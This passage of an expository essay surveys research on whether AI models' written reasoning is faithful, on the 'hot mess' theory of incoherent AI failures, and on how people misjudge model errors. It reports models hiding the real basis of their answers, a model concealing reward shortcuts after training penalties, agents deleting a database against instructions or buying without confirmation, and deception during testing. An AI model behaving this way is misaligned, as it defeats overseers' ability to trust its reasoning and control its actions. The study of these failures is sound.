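*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, because few users include hints in theirs. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first. One pair is "Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro?" and "Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River?" The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

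Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, often with the correct argument that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, its argument was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Either argument might seem reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering no and produced whatever argument would support that answer.

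The main experiment used ten answers to each question from fifteen chatbots and one model that had only been pretrained. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors went in the direction it favoured for similar questions. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance.

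That is the same Claude model that failed to mention 75% of the hints it used. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions, and the model presumably had no bias toward a wrong answer on most of them. Their method also misses any unfaithful reasoning that leads to consistent answers.

In some of the contradictory pairs, the reasoning may be faithful in both runs. A differently worded question may lead the model to recall different facts, and those facts may then actually produce its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out, but they could partly detect the model's leaning from its activations before the reasoning began.

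The researchers also looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n a certain equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of values for n = 2 that didn't work, and concluded, citing a "careful examination", that only n = 1 is possible. The answer was right, but one failed attempt doesn't rule out n = 2 or any larger number. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate chat, it classified the step as invalid. Claude could therefore apply the ordinary standard of proof, and its solution broke that standard without acknowledging the gap. The error didn't come from an alien logic in which one failure proves a general rule.

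### Altering the text

Researchers can also test what written reasoning contributes by changing it and seeing what happens to the answer. Kambhampati's laboratory did this in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small models, with half a billion parameters, only on mazes, and replaced the correct steps in the training data with irrelevant ones. Quanta Magazine reported that performance didn't suffer, but it described the replaced steps as a model's, which could suggest that someone had edited a chatbot's reasoning.

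Each maze in the training data came with a log of how a standard search program, A*, had solved it. A* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns that separate the cell from the goal. A cell that is three steps from the start, two rows from the goal and four columns from it has f = 3 + 6 = 9. Since every line of the log follows from fixed rules, a computer can check whether a log is valid, which nobody can do with pages of English.

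Models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a correct route. Valmeekam and colleagues trained other models on logs that belonged to different mazes. These models did about as well as the first group, and better on types of maze that were not in the training data. The logs in those models can't have contributed information about the maze being solved. This shows that text can help a model without meaning anything relevant, at least when the model has been trained to produce irrelevant text. A chatbot trained on human explanations may use its words quite differently.

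Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested much larger models. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, made the model answer at once, and measured the change in its confidence in the answer it had originally reached. They did this with the earlier steps intact, and again after altering the numbers in those steps too. If the two changes in confidence are d₁ and d₂, the step's score is

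(|d₁| + |d₂|) / 2.

Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence only from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, because they already contain the result. When the earlier steps are altered, the confidence is 50% if the step is intact and 21% if it is altered too. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.15, so the step matters even though the model could have reached the result without it. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less "decorative". On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. The often repeated claim that 30% to 60% of a model's reasoning steps have little causal effect comes from these figures.

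Some of the decorative steps looked like self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model still gave the wrong answer, so the check would have falsely reassured a reader.

But a decorative step can still be true. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total really did check it, though the second addition changed nothing. The experiment also found plenty of text that mattered. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. Both sorts of step appear side by side and look alike, so a reader has trouble telling them apart.

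Refusals seem to depend even less on the text. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B decide whether to comply with a request. Early activations already indicated the decision. The researchers also cut off the reasoning at various points and had the model complete its response eight times from each. The large majority of segments made no real difference. Reasoning also didn't make any of the models consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. It made three of them comply too readily and had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS. The researchers point out that some requests are so obviously harmful or harmless that a person wouldn't need to think about them either.

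### Dots in place of words

The most extreme alteration removes the words altogether. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small Llama model, with 34 million parameters, on two artificial puzzles. In one, the model must determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten in every column. The numbers 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. The model could not learn this puzzle when it had to answer immediately. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it was right every time, and it reached 94% accuracy on the other puzzle. Pfau and colleagues explain that the activations at each dot can hold the sum of a different pair of numbers, so the model then only has to look for a third number that completes one of the pairs.

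The model could use the dots only after special training on examples whose steps could all run in parallel. Commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports small gains in later models. On problems that require adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and a row of 50 counting numbers raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler didn't help when it came before the question, which suggests the models used the extra tokens to work on the problem.

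These gains are small, but they mean that a model can do part of its reasoning where no reader could follow it.

### Problems that need the words

Dots can't replace words on problems that need a long sequence of steps, and this is the best argument for taking written reasoning seriously. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before producing a token. Dots let it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them, because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far. A meaningful token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the next round of computation can build on it.

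Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups several hundred times. To follow each swap, you have to know where the ball was before it. Pfau and colleagues cite theoretical results that models can't solve long problems of this type without intermediate text, and that filler tokens don't help. These results depend on a standard assumption in complexity theory and concern problems that grow without limit, so a model may still track a few swaps in its activations. But beyond some length, the text must contain the ball's positions in some form.

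Written reasoning need not be readable to help a model. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that written reasoning in its tasks served mainly to store intermediate results, which mattered more than complete sentences. When the researchers replaced the results with special tokens, each standing for a whole number, models did even better at multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers, although a person could not understand the tokens without a key.

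Anthropic suggests that models may be unable to hide their true reasoning on harder tasks. But its own results show that difficulty alone doesn't stop them from hiding it, since the models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. A model can still hide its reasoning if it can reach the answer without writing that reasoning down, and a hint lets it do so however hard the question is.

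Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it could in principle do so misleadingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents it as somewhat reassuring that models are bad at deliberately shaping this text. However, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at it, so the reassurance does not apply equally to all models. Design changes could also reduce the need for text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which allows some reasoning outside the usual sequence of text. A model that runs its layers repeatedly before it writes can take more reasoning steps without recording them.

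### An accidental penalty

How much the written reasoning reveals also depends on training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the model failed to mention 36.4% of the shortcuts it took, up from 11.2%.

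Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that the training run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with such shortcuts appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased at that rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

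Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it faithful. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in simple experimental tasks, penalizing something in a model's final answer also removed it from the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers does little to encourage faithful reasoning. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to reason faithfully.

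### The reasons people give

People also misreport why they do things, so unfaithful explanations alone are not a sign of an alien logic. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Similarly, the explanations in the hint experiments left out an influence that the experimenters knew about.

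In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

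The comparison isn't exact, because these people gave their reasons after they had chosen, while a reasoning model writes before it answers. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more reliably when they say it aloud during a task than when they explain it afterwards. A model also writes its reasoning during the task, and on a long problem like the one with the cups, that reasoning may be as reliable as thinking aloud. But Claude's work on the cosine shows that reasoning written before the answer can still be an argument for an answer that was already fixed.

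Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers made these mistakes because people usually don't observe the causes of their own behaviour, and instead give whatever cause seems plausible in their culture. In other experiments, people who had only heard a description of a situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Such reasons are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

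Models learn from human text what a plausible explanation is. If Nisbett and Wilson's account also fits models, a model's explanations will tend to be accurate when it reasons as people do, but they will tend to describe human reasoning even when it does something else, as when Claude said it had carried the one. Unless a problem forces the model to write its steps down, its written reasoning would therefore be least reliable when its process differs most from ours.

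## What kinds of failure to expect, and whether people can foresee them

Written reasoning doesn't always show what a model is doing, so people who rely on models also need to know what kinds of failure to prepare for. Safety researchers often describe a system that steadily pursues a wrong goal. In the standard example, an extremely capable machine told to make paperclips takes over the world so that it can make more of them. A different danger is a system that pursues no goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compare such a system's failures to industrial accidents. Their summary of the study gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

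These dangers call for different precautions. A system with a steady wrong goal may cooperate until its goal conflicts with ours, so a good record is weak evidence that it is safe, and every copy of it may fail in the same way. An erratic system is more likely to show its faults early, and ordinary precautions against accidents should help, such as a second check before any irreversible step. The paperclip machine, with its steady goal, may reason perfectly by the standards of logic and probability, while the erratic plant operator breaks a norm of practical reasoning, that one's actions should serve one's aims.

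### Does intelligence make a system single-minded?

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher who later worked on the study with Hägele, pointed out that the paperclip story assumes a machine more intelligent than people will also be more coherent, meaning that everything it does serves one fixed goal. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, they are seldom pursuing some other clear goal, and a small change to the prompt often changes what they do. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that serving only one goal is a very strong constraint on a complex system, and one that should get harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, and called this the hot mess theory.

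Sohl-Dickstein tested this idea in a pilot experiment. He had five scientists rank 60 creatures, well-known people, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The coherence ranking is the weaker of the two. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so those ranking coherence may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that a clever creature's actions may look incoherent only because we don't understand its plans.

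One reader of the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* remarked that its idea of coherence seems to favour simple responses to a stimulus, since the essay placed a thermostat among the most coherent things. Another reader rejected the claim that work on AI risk assumes coherent machines, and was planning for AI systems about as messy as people.

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised what may be the most serious difficulty, which is that a less coherent agent can still be more dangerous if it is more capable. An agent's effectiveness depends roughly on its total capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a common purpose. An agent with a capability of 10 that directs 80% of it at one goal applies 8 units to that goal. An agent with a capability of 30 that directs only 50% applies 15, so it would be more dangerous if the goal were bad.

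### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measure of coherence that didn't depend on anyone's impressions. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means statistical bias, the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and not a cognitive bias like the one in the Linda problem. Variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

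error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one in six of ten runs. Let the right answer be (1, 0) and the wrong one (0, 1). The squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2, so the average squared error over the ten runs is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The model's average answer is (0.6, 0.4), and its squared distance from the right answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the squared bias. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. A model that gives the wrong answer every time has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

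On a single question, error-incoherence can be higher for an accurate model than for one that guesses blindly. With two possible answers and a probability w of being wrong, the error is 2w and the variance is 2w(1 − w), so the error-incoherence is 1 − w, the probability of being right. A model that is right in 99 runs out of 100 scores 0.99, while one that guesses blindly among four options scores 0.5. The effect is weaker over a whole test, because Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and the error over all questions before dividing variance by error, and a question that the model nearly always gets right adds little to either sum. Their main results use a related measure of error designed for probabilities, but they report that squared error gives similar results.

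### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 runs per question unless they noted otherwise.

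In every setting tested, models' errors were less consistent on questions where they wrote more reasoning on average or, when repairing software, took more actions. On one open-ended question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

Models write more on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, split at the median length of reasoning. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several runs reduced the variance as statistical theory predicts, but a system can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

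The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of general knowledge questions. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In an artificial experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, the models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

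They infer from these results that advanced AI is likely to fail inconsistently on complex tasks, and that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model will learn to do it consistently, and better training will make that failure more consistent.

### Objections to the hot mess study

The study drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the researchers conflate their technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but it could still coherently pursue goals contrary to our interests. Conversely, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as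 extremely coherent.

The same critic objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a wrong goal. In the artificial experiment, the small models consistently missed the lowest point because they were bad at the task, not because they were aiming at something else, so it is hard to see what the fall in their bias implies about systems that might have aims of their own. The critic also accuses the researchers of selective emphasis, because in most of the experiments on size, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'.

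Deception is a further problem. A system that behaves well only while it is being tested will make few errors in the tests, and those few may well be random. The researchers replied that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true of its behaviour as a whole, but measurements would reveal the bias only if they were taken while the system was acting on its hidden goal.

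The team accepted part of the criticism. One member wrote that consistency of errors across runs would be a better name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. In the revised summary, the team uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. But they still consider it good news when variance accounts for a high share of a model's errors, because a model that strayed from its training would then be unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal in every copy or for long. They also argue that measured trends have often held from small models to large ones, and they trust such trends more than thought experiments.

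The distinction between consistency across runs and consistency within a run matters for safety. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* describes a hypothetical system that arbitrarily adopts a harmful goal, perhaps because someone insulted it and it is imitating human anger, and then pursues that goal intelligently. If the system adopted a different goal in each run, the formula would count most of its error as variance, even though each run would be an example of the first danger, a capable system steadily pursuing a harmful goal.

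Another critic argues that the experiments don't establish what causes the main result, even when they compare runs on the same question. For many questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only a few of the answers, while a long one can lead to more of them. The questions themselves would then make longer runs scatter over more answers, whatever system was reasoning. Suppose that short runs on a four-option question are right 60% of the time and otherwise always choose the same tempting wrong answer. Their error-incoherence is 0.6, as before. If long runs are also right 60% of the time but spread their errors evenly over the three wrong answers, their error-incoherence is 0.73. Accuracy is the same in both groups, which matches what Hägele and colleagues found.

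This objection is a good reason not to say that long reasoning makes models incoherent, but it weakens the forecast less. If long tasks offer more ways to go wrong, people who give models long tasks should still expect varied failures, whether the cause lies in the tasks or the models.

### Steady failures on easy tasks

Newer models show both patterns. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every task six times.

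OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, failing 2.2% of single attempts. The chance that it would fail all four attempts at the same task was 2.1%, so almost all its failures were repeated failures on the same few tasks. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, failed 31.3% of single attempts and had a 16.4% chance of failing all four, so many of its failures would have disappeared on another attempt. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. It also supports the critics, since a model that miscounts mugs every time is limited in its ability to see pictures and doesn't have a goal of miscounting.

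On longer tasks, better models are not clearly more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents that browse the web, handle files or serve airline customers. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially across those releases, but reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the multiple-choice tests of Pinhanez and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were much more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

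The scoring may be part of the explanation. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 0 for p = 0.5 and 0.64 for p = 0.9, but it is 1 for a model that always fails. A small model could therefore earn a high score by failing consistently.

Rabanser and colleagues also list failures outside the laboratory. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. Such reports don't show which danger caused these failures. To find out, someone would have to run the same system in the same situation many times and see whether it repeated the failure.

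### Predicting a machine from oneself

Consistent failures are easier to guard against than erratic ones, but only if people know where they will occur. We can often guess where a colleague will go wrong. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that human errors tend to come at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and will often admit to not knowing the subject. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Institutions have built safeguards around such patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count surgical instruments after an operation.

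Schneier and Sanders argue that these safeguards fit language models badly because the models' mistakes seem to come at random, without clustering by topic or any drop in the models' confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They grant that people share some of this strangeness, since the wording of an opinion poll changes people's answers too.

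Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people predict a model's performance from what they have already seen of it, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They explain why this matters with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler calculus of a single variable. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will naturally trust it with the easier kind. If that user gives it 100 questions of each of the three types, it will get a third of them wrong, while a user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic will see no errors.

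In one survey, people judged how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then judged again. The survey collected 18,972 such pairs of judgements, on questions from 79 tests. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's judgement about the other. A computer model could partly predict the revisions people did make. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's expectations.

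Vafa and colleagues then used these patterns to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. If a model answers a question correctly, y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. If b is a person's confidence that the answer will be right, the score before a final rescaling is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where α is the weight on doubting a wrong answer. When α was 1, so that both kinds of success counted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When α was 99, as for a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last. Seeing it answer one question well led people to expect too much of it elsewhere. The margin was small, though, since all eight models then scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The expectations also came from the computer model of the survey answers, and not from people who had watched GPT-4 at work.

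Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing at the end of a football match in which players had swapped places, but then failed a nearly identical question about Alice. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, seeing the model answer the first question correctly had made people more confident that it would get the second one right.

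People also predict a machine's choices from their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, then earned rewards for predicting what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to expect the model to choose what they had chosen, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

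In a further experiment, He and colleagues asked participants to make predictions about other people instead of GPT-4o. Participants relied on their own choices to about the same extent, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. So people seem to use the same method for both, rather than having a special illusion about machines. The method works tolerably well on other people, because they are similar to the person predicting, and less well on GPT-4o.

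### Where the newest models fail

Kelly and colleagues found that people and models can fail on very different tasks. While preparing their test, they had four people try each of 315 candidate tasks. People did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, with 76% right, and best on pictures, with 84%. The models showed the opposite order on the final tasks, scoring 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

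The selection of tasks probably exaggerates this contrast, because a task was considered only if people should find it easy and at least one model had failed it. Misperceiving a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the contrast isn't mainly about logic. Still, the contrast is evidence that models' mistakes cluster, though not where a person's own experience would suggest.

Success on one task was also a poor predictor of success on its close variants. In one group of four spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three together for 11. Someone who had seen a model solve those three would have had no reason to expect it to fail the fourth. About 8% of the wrong answers came from a more familiar mistake, either answering the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, as several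 models did with the golden sheep.

### Missing signs of trustworthiness

We judge whether people are trustworthy by more than their past successes. Some AI safety researchers argue that these judgements depend on subtle signs, such as nervousness in someone who is lying, and that people evolved both to show these signs and to notice them. Language models did not evolve this way, so there is no reason to expect the same signs from them. Passing the bar exam is also better evidence about a person than about a model, because a person who passes usually has the other abilities a lawyer needs. These researchers argue that training makes the problem worse, because developers reward responses that people approve of, so a model may learn to sound trustworthy whether or not it is. Models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them suggests that this already happens.

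A reassuring manner is poor evidence about a model, but researchers have other evidence. They can run a model thousands of times and study its activations, which they can't do with a job applicant. They can also prompt it to rate its confidence and compare the ratings with its results. Rabanser and colleagues did this with each agent after it had finished a task. Recent models were better calibrated, so when they reported 80% confidence, their success rate was closer to 80%.

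A model can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. A model that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Recent models were generally better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures in customer service tasks. They were not noticeably better on tasks with web browsing and files, and some of the newest were worse. How often models express doubt also varies by developer. Kelly and colleagues used a model to classify wrong answers, and it labelled 39% of those from Anthropic's models as hedged, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. The researchers didn't classify the right answers, so we don't know whether hedged answers were more likely to be wrong.

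The evidence on whether people learn an AI system's weak points from experience is discouraging. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, and that they keep expecting this after seeing otherwise. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's use of an AI tool more than errors on hard ones, since an error on an easy task suggests that human ideas of difficulty don't apply. People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but the difficulty of the tasks it failed made no significant difference. Errors on easy tasks did change what people said they expected of the tool.

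Mistakes that no person would make can be useful if a person checks the work. If a person and a machine each miss 10% of the faults in a design, together they catch every fault if they miss different ones, but the second check adds nothing if they miss the same ones. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids that made mistakes only where people did with aids that made mistakes only where most people were right. People found the human-like aids more useful and were more willing to accept their advice when it contradicted their own view. But the other aids improved people's accuracy slightly more, presumably because those aids were right about the cases that people found hard.

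## Whether unfamiliar reasoning brings unfamiliar values

Checking a model's reasoning for mistakes doesn't reveal what the model will do with its conclusions. A doctor and a poisoner may calculate the same lethal dose, one to stay below it and the other to exceed it. Similarly, a model could follow every norm of logic and probability while pursuing aims that most people would reject, or share people's aims but reason badly about how to achieve them.

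### Reasoning and wanting

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A driver can infer that a bridge has collapsed, but she will take another road only if she wants to reach her destination. Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit because he wrongly thinks it tastes good. So a preference can be monstrous without breaking any rule of inference. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

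The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine could turn the world into paperclips because making them is its final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a model trained on human text is as likely to care about paperclips as about people.

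Other philosophers think that reasoning well includes recognising moral reasons. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows how bad the agony will feel. His preferences can be consistent, but he still seems irrational. If he is, rationality requires more than consistency. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that it also requires concern for others. Someone who accepts that her own future pain gives her a reason to prevent it, though she doesn't feel it now, should accept that other people's pain gives her a reason too. A follower of Hume can reply that Parfit's man seems irrational only because hardly anyone shares his preferences.

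Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Parfit and Nagel are right. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine might have that skill without whatever ability lets people recognise moral reasons. People have to examine a model's values separately from its logic whether Hume or Nagel is right. On Hume's view, neither a flawless proof nor a strange way of adding numbers is evidence about a model's aims. Nagel's view implies that a complete reasoner would have good aims, but rewarding a model for correct mathematics may not produce such a reasoner.

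### Stereotypes behind acceptable answers

A model's answers may look fair even if stereotypes affect how it reaches them. Developers train models not to express prejudice, and recent models express less of it. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) looked for traces of stereotypes in how models process information rather than in their answers. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or faces into categories as fast as they can. People are usually faster when the pairing fits a stereotype, such as when the same key stands for men's names and career words.

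In the version for models, the prompt lists names and words for each category and then gives a rule, such as always putting men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse. The model must then classify a name like Steve. Either rule determines the answer, so both should be equally easy to follow. Lee and Lai counted the tokens in the model's written reasoning instead of measuring response times. They ran ten such tests, in twenty wordings each, on five reasoning models from 2025.

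OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53% more reasoning on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 8B mostly showed the same pattern. In all six tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote more when the rule followed the stereotype. It also refused 21% of the requests, mostly in that same condition, while o3-mini refused less often and mostly when the rule went against the stereotype.

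Longer reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. All five models also wrote more when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. A rule that conflicts with most of a model's training text may take more text to follow. The experiment also measured effort, not the fairness of the answers, so it can't show that outputs have come closer to human values while the processing has not. The pattern is also a familiar one, since people show it on the original test.

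The associations matter more if they affect decisions. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports biased associations in all ten models tested, and stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Written reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, but the effect varied with the model and the kind of stereotype.

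### Moral advice

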